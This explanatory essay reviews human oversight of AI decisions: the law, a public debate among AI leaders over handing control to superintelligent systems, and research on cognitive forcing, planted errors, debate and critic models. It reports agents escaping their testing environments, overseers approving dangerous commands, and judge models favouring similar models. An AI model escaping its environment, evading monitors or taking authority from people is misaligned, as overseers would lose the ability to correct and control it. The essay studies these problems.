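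An older law, the General Data Protection Regulation, limits decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have serious effects on someone. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for companies to avoid this limit by having an employee sign off on whatever the computer produces.

A lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from the credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a probability and the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. Otherwise, the applicant might be unable to get a proper explanation from either company, because SCHUFA would say it hadn't decided anything and the lender wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

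Under the ruling, the legal question depends on how people use a score, not just on who has the final say. It is less clear how a court should measure this, since a loan officer who nearly always follows the score may still read every file carefully. A court would learn more from how often she follows scores known to be wrong.

Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that research on human oversight pays too much attention to the professional who uses the AI and too little to the person she is judging. The SCHUFA ruling helps here by giving applicants rights against the agency that scored them. Even where the law permits an automated decision, applicants can often demand that a human review it. An applicant who objects may supply facts that the score left out, and the radiologists became more accurate when they had information that the AI lacked.

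### Liability and professional licences

Courts can give a company a financial reason to keep its reviewers by awarding damages for errors. Suppose each review costs €2, the AI is wrong in 1% of cases, and the reviewer catches half of its errors. The company spends €400 for every error she catches, so keeping her saves money only if an uncaught error would cost more than that. If the AI's error rate falls to 0.1%, the break-even figure rises to €4,000. A fixed level of damages therefore gives the company less reason to keep the reviewer as the AI improves.

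From 9 December 2026 the EU's revised Product Liability Directive will make producers of defective software liable for certain kinds of harm without the victim having to prove negligence. This may lead them to build safer systems, but the directive doesn't require them to have anyone check the output. Courts can sometimes order safeguards directly. EconoTimes reports that California wants such an order in its lawsuit against OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped their testing environments.

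Licensing laws keep people in place more directly, because they reserve certain decisions for qualified professionals. Since 2025, for example, California has required that a licensed doctor or other qualified health professional make any health insurer's decision to deny care as medically unnecessary. Such a rule removes the advantage of fully automating the decision, but an insurer can still save money by hurrying the doctor.

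ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) reports that an algorithm at the American insurer Cigna picked out claims to reject, and doctors signed the rejections in batches. Over two months in 2022, they rejected more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed this account. The algorithm was much simpler than a language model, but 1.2 seconds is too little time for a doctor to check the output of either.

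### When oversight protects the system

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that weak oversight can be worse than none. He surveyed 41 policies and compared the oversight they require with research on how people use algorithms. He concluded that people mostly can't provide that oversight, and that the policies legitimise faulty or controversial systems by making them look safe. An official can answer any objection to an algorithm by saying that a human makes the final decision.

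Green wants governments to reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that using one is appropriate and that people can oversee it in the way proposed, and the public would be able to review its case. The later experiments with paid testers, who approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, support his doubts about people's ability to oversee algorithms. His claim about legitimacy is harder to test, because nobody knows how many agencies would have given up their algorithms without a human reviewer to point to.

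The reviewer may also take the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human in an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The human, however, can end up protecting the system and its makers, because people hold her responsible for failures she had little power to prevent. Gaube and colleagues similarly warn of arrangements that give people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm".

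In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while driving itself. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber for failing to guard against complacency in safety drivers, whose job was to watch a car that usually drove well. She was partly at fault, but her inattention was also a foreseeable result of the job.

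Defenders of weak human roles can reply that a person who misses most errors is still useful because she can veto flagrant mistakes and clearly wrong orders. She can also be a witness. ProPublica's account of Cigna relied partly on a former company doctor who described rejecting claims fifty at a time, and a fully automated system would have had no such doctor. She also has to answer for the decision, so the person it harms has somebody to question.

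These benefits are real, and they matter especially if Kulveit and colleagues are right that institutions behave better when they depend on human cooperation. But a witness needs access to information about what happened and protection if she reports it. The person who answers for a decision also needs the power to change it, or she becomes what Elish calls a crumple zone, taking the blame for something she couldn't control. A government could keep the human role for these benefits and still follow Green's advice not to count it as protection against errors until a test shows that the human catches them.

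### The dispute among AI leaders

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about whether people should keep the final say. Earlier that month, *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quoted an employee of a large AI laboratory who expected a hopefully benevolent AI to rule humanity. "It's not my preferred outcome," he told Teslo, but he saw no alternative once superintelligence arrived. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this attitude the industry's "silent consensus." The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports a lecture in which he said, "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable," and urged his audience to reject the consensus.

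*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 25 November 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. It quoted the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February 2026 that "we really want to turn it over" to AI when lives or safety are at stake, but that there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions.

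Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Neither named Anthropic, but an Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote in a post that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or ..." (quoted in Castro, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, 2026). He opposes letting AI govern people but thinks giving it more autonomy is clearly desirable in many cases for tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects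 notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026).

Commentators disagree about whether to believe Amodei's denial. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his earlier remarks, and Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism*, doesn't believe him. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks the denial matches what Amodei has consistently said in public and calls the original report's framing uncharitable, since everyone who uses an agent gives it some power to decide.

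Amodei's distinction between governing and carrying out tasks is clear for a self-driving car, because people still make the traffic laws. It is less clear for an institution such as a welfare office, which can hand over its judgement one task at a time without deciding to let AI govern. If an AI assesses every claim and writes every briefing about how the rules are working, ministers can still change the rules, but they may have no independent way of telling whether they should.

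Supporters of handing some decisions to AI argue that refusing would be irrational, or even unethical, once AI is demonstrably better at preventing deaths. This is a strong argument for driving, since anyone can count crashes. Mills also cites a 2024 essay in which Amodei imagined one possible economy where AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. No similar count would show whether the systems were doing that well, because people disagree about what a good distribution is.

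On 30 November Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes to "place limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". It also praises competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power. The two aims conflict if a company that accepts a limit falls behind one that doesn't. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon", quoted by Mowshowitz, wrote that "it is easy to be against handoff in principle", but that organisations end up giving more of themselves to the machines, whatever their original goals.

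Mowshowitz thinks none of the companies has a workable alternative to handing over control, and the only one he knows of is not to build superintelligent AI. The computer scientist Boaz Barak is more hopeful. He wants people to stay in control with the help of AI that monitors other AI, but concedes that this would require capping the rate of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to do that. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, makes the more modest proposal that companies report to the government how much of their AI development they have automated. A company could keep all its reviewers while they caught almost nothing, so these reports would be more informative if they also included how many of the agents' errors the remaining staff catch.

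## Which arrangements make people who work with AI better overseers?

Reviewers who miss most of an AI's errors may catch more of them under a different routine. The change with the most experimental support is requiring reviewers to think about a case before they can accept the AI's answer.

### Judging before seeing the answer

Researchers call such a step cognitive forcing. Medicine and aviation used the idea long before AI, for example in checklists and "diagnostic time-outs", in which a doctor stops to ask what else could explain the symptoms.

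Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute that tasted similar. A simulated AI made suggestions, and on a quarter of the meals it picked the wrong ingredient to remove. In the ordinary designs, people saw its suggestion and explanation at once. In the forcing designs, they had to decide before they saw the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it. The table shows how often they picked the right ingredient to remove:

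| | No AI | AI's answer shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people followed it 64% of the time if they saw its answer at once and 48% of the time with forcing. Forcing recovered almost half of the accuracy they had lost on these meals by using the AI, but they still did much worse than people without AI.

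Forcing probably makes people less accurate when the AI is right. Judging by the averages in the table, people then picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw the AI's answer at once and 67% of the time with forcing. If neither effect changed in size, forcing would lower overall accuracy when the AI was wrong in fewer than about one case in five. A hospital might still accept that loss to catch more of the AI's dangerous mistakes.

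The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a short wait. It does help explain why few products include a forcing step. Users rated the forcing designs as more complex, and the more people trusted a design and wanted to use it, the worse they did when the AI was wrong. A company that chooses the design its users like best could easily make them worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

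Newer tests have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients were likely to become violent. Three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't much enjoy hard thinking. This is a problem for employers who hope one extra step will work for their whole staff.

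### Questions about a plan

Many AI agents present a plan before they act, and a user could answer questions about the plan more quickly than she could do the task. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks. The researchers had put errors into three of the five tasks. Before giving a verdict, some participants had to identify assumptions behind steps in the plan, some had to predict what would happen if an important step changed, and some did both. A control group got no such questions.

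People who looked for assumptions accepted significantly fewer faulty drafts than people who considered changes to the plan, but not significantly fewer than the control group. After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, they were less likely than the control group to give accurate feedback. Ghosh and colleagues recommend questions about assumptions, but their results don't show that asking them is better than asking nothing. Participants thought the two kinds of question together were the most helpful, but the combination had no clear advantage either.

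Warnings take less effort than quizzes, and Vicente and Matute, in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found that they could reduce the influence of a biased AI on people's decisions in three experiments set in a medical context. In one experiment, they presented the AI's error rate as either a rate of accuracy or a risk of error, and emphasising the risk worked better. People seem to take more care when they hear, for example, that an AI is wrong in one case out of twenty than when they hear that it is 95% accurate, even though both describe the same error rate.

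Another idea is to explain only part of the AI's answer, so the user has to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 who corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced reliance on incorrect suggestions. However, *AI Watchdog* notes that partial solutions are less effective at this than complete ones. It also cites five studies, with 731 people in all, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem.

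An AI's explanation can help people catch its errors when checking the explanation takes less work than doing the task themselves. Anyone can trace a complete route through a maze and see whether it hits a wall, so showing the whole route makes an error easy to find. An official can't as easily check an explanation of why an asylum seeker's account is implausible. She would have to read the transcript to know whether the explanation was right, and by then she would have done the work herself.

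### What to do with a first judgement

Forensic scientists have a related problem, because an examiner who knows that the police have a suspect may see a match in a smudged fingerprint. *A Forensic Science-Based Model* (2025) argues that knowing about one's biases is not enough to remove them. It recommends Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded, a procedure that controls the order in which an expert receives information. The examiner would study the print and write down what she saw before learning anything about the suspect.

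A reviewer can wait to see an AI's answer until she has formed her own. This protects her first judgement, but she still has to work out how to combine it with the AI's. The radiologists in the X-ray experiment had their own opinions and still counted the same evidence twice. Committing to an answer first may also make her reluctant to change it when the AI is right.

The written first judgement is useful even if she combines it badly with the AI's. Mitchell and colleagues point out that it leaves a record others can examine. An employer who compares her first answers with the AI's from year to year can see whether she has started to make the same mistakes as the AI, which the employer couldn't see from her final answers.

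The main drawback is the time required. The analyst with two hundred documents to assess has to read them to form her own view, so the summary no longer saves her any time. She could instead read the documents first for only a random sample of reports. If she handles 1,000 reports a year and does this for one in ten, she gives up a tenth of the time that the summaries save and produces 100 independent judgements. An agent's user could similarly take the extra step only for irreversible actions, much as Nagarajan would have an implant require confirmation only when the risk is serious.

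### Feedback

People can't learn when to distrust an AI if they never find out when it was wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the 74 studies behind Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 finding that human–AI teams did worse on average than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. In a typical study, participants handled 30 cases in a single session, with no practice, and never learned which of their answers were right. Only ten of the studies included conditions where participants got that feedback.

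The table gives the estimated synergy (the gain over the better partner alone), in standard deviations.

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.17 | +0.12 |
| Experiments in which the AI explained its answers | −0.31 | +0.30 |

Feedback made no detectable difference when the AI gave no explanations. A plausible reason is that people who see both explanations and outcomes can learn which explanations to distrust. For example, a radiologist might notice that an AI's reports of pneumonia tend to be wrong when it highlights the edge of the image.

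The estimates are uncertain. Only 24 of the 370 comparisons involved both explanations and feedback, and the estimate for those 24 is compatible with either a small loss or a gain. No study gave feedback to some people and withheld it from others on the same task, so the tasks that came with feedback may have suited human–AI teams better.

Results can also improve without better checking. In three studies with data on each case, participants learned over time to follow an AI that was more accurate than they were, provided the task gave them useful signals. That raises accuracy, but people who have learned to defer could catch fewer of the AI's errors. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, people who received feedback and payment rejected the AI's wrong answers about twice as often as others did, which is more direct evidence of better checking.

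Reviewers learn slowly from feedback when errors are rare. If an AI is wrong in 1% of cases, a reviewer who reviews 500 cases and finds out whether the AI was right in all of them sees about five errors, which may have little in common. In many jobs, reviewers find out late or not at all.

### Pooling separate judgements

The most impressive results from combining people and AI come from a study in which they worked separately. *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses that medical professionals and five leading AI models made for over 2,100 written cases. The researchers knew the correct diagnosis for each case. They used a computer to form groups, combined the diagnoses within each group and compared the groups' accuracy.

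Groups of AI models did better on average than 85% of the human diagnosticians. But when the models failed, people often knew the answer, and mixed groups did better than groups of people or models alone. Adding even one model to a group of people, or one person to a group of models, improved results substantially, and groups with several of each did best.

The advantage came from people and models making different errors, and it was greatest on open-ended questions. Suppose a patient has heart failure. Three doctors diagnose heart failure, heart failure and bronchitis, while three models diagnose pneumonia, pneumonia and heart failure. The models alone would choose pneumonia, but all six together would choose heart failure, with three votes against two for pneumonia and one for bronchitis. Wrong answers to an open question tend to scatter because there are many ways to be wrong, while right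 answers coincide. This doesn't happen with a yes-or-no question, because everyone who is wrong gives the same answer.

Here, people and models were combined without working closely together. Nobody had to decide whether to trust a model's answer, so there was no risk of trusting it too much. The result supports keeping people involved, but it counts against having them do their thinking through the machine, because that would tend to make their errors more alike.

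An organisation can turn the pooling of human and AI answers into oversight by having someone investigate disagreements. Pooling alone produces an answer without anyone noticing an error. If the AI is wrong in 5% of yes-or-no cases, a person is wrong in 20%, and their errors are unrelated, they will disagree in 23% of cases, including 80% of those the AI gets wrong. A second person who looks only at the disagreements will find that the AI is wrong in about one out of six, which is often enough to hold her attention.

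The drawback is that somebody has to judge every case, or at least a sample, from the beginning. The study also used written descriptions rather than real patients, and tested diagnosis, not treatment. Pooling is harder to apply to an agent, because two people given the same programming task may write different code that works equally well. A mixed group also keeps its advantage only while its human members can still diagnose without AI.

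### Planted errors

Airport security staff look at X-ray images of thousands of bags, almost none of which contain a weapon. For more than two decades, many airports have used software that occasionally adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real bag. The screener then learns that it was a test and whether she passed. Her employer uses the results to estimate how many real weapons she would miss.

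Mitchell and colleagues propose that employers do the same with agents, inserting known errors into an agent's work to see whether the user catches them. A user who misses too many would take a break, move to another task or get more training.

When errors are rare, ordinary audits can't replace tests with planted errors. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors in 10,000 cases and a reviewer misses half of them. An auditor who carefully rechecks 500 of the cases she approved will find two or three errors on average. If she had missed only a quarter, he would find one or two, so he can hardly tell a mediocre reviewer from a fairly good one. With 100 planted errors, a reviewer who misses half would catch about 50 and one who misses a quarter would catch about 75, a difference too large to put down to chance.

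The dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers were planted errors, and they revealed a weakness that approval rates alone could not show.

Planted errors also give reviewers feedback that real errors are too rare to provide. If a reviewer handles 100 cases a day and the AI gets one wrong, planting four more errors gives her five to catch, and she can find out immediately whether she caught the four planted ones. This may keep her more alert, but nobody has yet tested whether planting errors helps people catch more of an AI agent's real errors. Planting errors in a live system is risky unless something reliably removes the ones reviewers miss.

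If the errors planted in a test are cruder than the AI's own, a reviewer can catch nearly all of them and still miss the real ones. Ghanem's comparison of the miss rates for planted and real errors would reveal this. Employers could avoid much of the problem by reusing real AI errors that customers or auditors later found. They also need to count how many correct outputs the reviewer rejects.

This kind of monitoring is surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and an employer might use the results to set people's pay. Reviewers would then have a strong reason to look for planted errors rather than real ones. It would be safer to use the results to adjust workloads and to decide how much to rely on human review.

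### Separate roles, rotation and unaided practice

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the overseer be someone who doesn't benefit from approving the AI's work. A programmer who wants her agent to finish quickly has a reason to approve what it does. Gaube and colleagues similarly treat oversight as separate from the task, with its own people and time. In their example, a radiologist uses an AI to look for bleeding in brain scans, a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and a safety officer watches for gradual changes in the AI's performance.

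They divide this layer further by what each person can see and change. One person corrects individual reports in real time. Another reviews results over many weeks and might discover that the AI misses bleeding more often in older patients, which no single scan would reveal, and have the system retrained. A compliance officer can require a change when a system breaks the rules. This arrangement gives the hospital several chances to notice a problem, but it also lets each person assume that someone else is checking.

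The Home Office's asylum pilots came close to such a separation, because specialists checked the AI's summaries before officials saw them. The specialists removed some summaries, which shows that separate checkers can find errors, but not how many they missed or whether the officials would have found the same ones. A separate checker also has to be paid, and knows less about the task than the person who delegated it.

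Rotation moves people between tasks, or between working with and without AI, to limit fatigue and dependence. Working without AI also maintains the skills needed to check its output. In two of the colonoscopy studies, doctors used AI in some examinations and not in others. Detection without AI fell in the Polish study but not in the Japanese one, and neither study compared doctors who alternated with doctors who always used AI.

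Practice should include finding errors. If a programmer spends one day in twenty without AI, her employer loses at most 5% of the time the AI would have saved. But if she spends that day writing simple code, she may get no better at diagnosing subtle faults. Half a day repairing an agent's faulty code might be more useful.

Mitchell and colleagues collect these and other measures in an inventory drawn from several fields. Theirs is a position paper, so it doesn't test any of them. The table compares some of the items with the evidence from people who work with AI:

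| Measure | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Write down a judgement before seeing the AI's | Helped in one experiment alongside other forcing designs; later tests of forcing are mixed |
| Answer questions about a plan's assumptions | Tested, with no clear gain over asking nothing |
| Plant known errors | Good for measuring how many errors people miss; untested as a way to improve agent oversight |
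| Give checking to someone who doesn't benefit from approval | In use, but without a controlled comparison |
| Alternate between assisted and unaided work | Indirect and conflicting |
| Enforce breaks and share long tasks between shifts | Untested for overseers of AI agents |
| Track whether a reviewer asks for more evidence as the stakes rise | Untested; Mitchell and colleagues' own proposal |
| Track whether an agent's style becomes easier to skim as its reviewer tires | Untested; Mitchell and colleagues' own proposal |

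Breaks, shifts and planted errors don't depend on people noticing that they are tired. Cognitive forcing is weaker in this respect, because someone who has stopped paying attention can write down a careless judgement as easily as she can click "approve".

### Can AI help people check AI?

None of these measures will help if the work is too long or too difficult for a person to judge. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* gives the example of models that write millions of lines of code too complicated for people to follow. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of supervising AI more capable than its supervisors.

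In 2018, researchers at OpenAI proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which has the better case. If one system defends the summary of the analyst's two hundred documents, the other could point to the page that contradicts it. She would need to read only that page instead of thousands. The method depends on the opposing system finding the page, and on her recognising that it matters more than the first system's reply.

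A simpler approach is to train a model to write critiques. In 2022 OpenAI found that people noticed more flaws in summaries when a model pointed out possible ones. Two years later, its critic for computer code caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did but also reported bugs that weren't there. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, because they could look at each line it flagged and see whether the complaint was true.

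More recent work supports this conclusion. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which people became better at verifying and steering an AI's data analysis when it divided the work into smaller goals and assumptions that they could edit. Like a good critique, these smaller pieces give the user something specific to check. If a second AI only reports "this looks correct", she has to take its word too.

That second opinion may also be wrong for the same reason as the first. Shashwat Goel and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models improved, and that models acting as judges favoured models similar to themselves. A second model therefore gives an overseer less protection than an independent check would, even if the two models come from different companies.

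### When the checker has to use judgement

AI checkers do well when they have something concrete to find. The classifier in Anthropic's experiment, for example, stopped far more dangerous commands than the human testers did. But much oversight involves vaguer questions, such as whether a plan is worth carrying out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models answer one such question, which of two AI safety research proposals is better.

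Baig and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to write the proposals and asked experienced safety researchers to score them. The researchers first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Agreement between researchers was only 53% before discussion, but rose to 68% for revised scores in which they were strongly confident. The final test consists of 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree with the label on these pairs 77% of the time.

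The frontier models agreed with about 41% to 60% of the labels, and guessing would give 50%. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, but each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so even its result was barely distinguishable from guessing. The test also can't reliably rank the models. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol were among the best models on general tests of agents but scored near chance here, so doing well on those tests doesn't guarantee good judgement about research proposals.

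Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs of proposals that answered different questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answered the same question, models gave too much weight to how well each one answered it. A proposal can answer its question neatly and still depend on a technique that won't work.

The labels are opinions, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which would succeed. One reader commenting on *TASTE* doubted that the judges had enough resources to form a considered view. If the experts are wrong, a model that disagrees with them might be right. But the models tested would still be little help to an overseer who wants to apply the experts' standards.

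Suppose she agrees with the labels 77% of the time, the model agrees 60% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. She and the model will disagree about 45% of the pairs. What she does then determines whether the model helps her:

| When the model disagrees with her, she | Her final agreement with the labels |
|---|---|
| Keeps her own answer | 77% |
| Changes her answer half the time | 68.5% |
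| Always changes her answer | 60% |

She would be right in 69% of the disagreements, so without further information she should never change her answer just because the model disagrees. She can still take a disagreement as a reason to look again or ask a colleague, but she would then re-examine nearly half of the pairs, and the model would be right in fewer than one in three of those. Judging before she sees the model's choice at least lets her know when they disagree. If she sees the model's choice first, she may never form the better opinion she would have reached on her own.

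Models do better at some other parts of research. *TasteVal* (2026) found that the best model beat human experts at designing experiments. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared new models with a leading political scientist's published work. The models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. So an overseer could reasonably ask such a model whether a study can answer its question, but she has less reason to trust its view of whether the question is worth asking.
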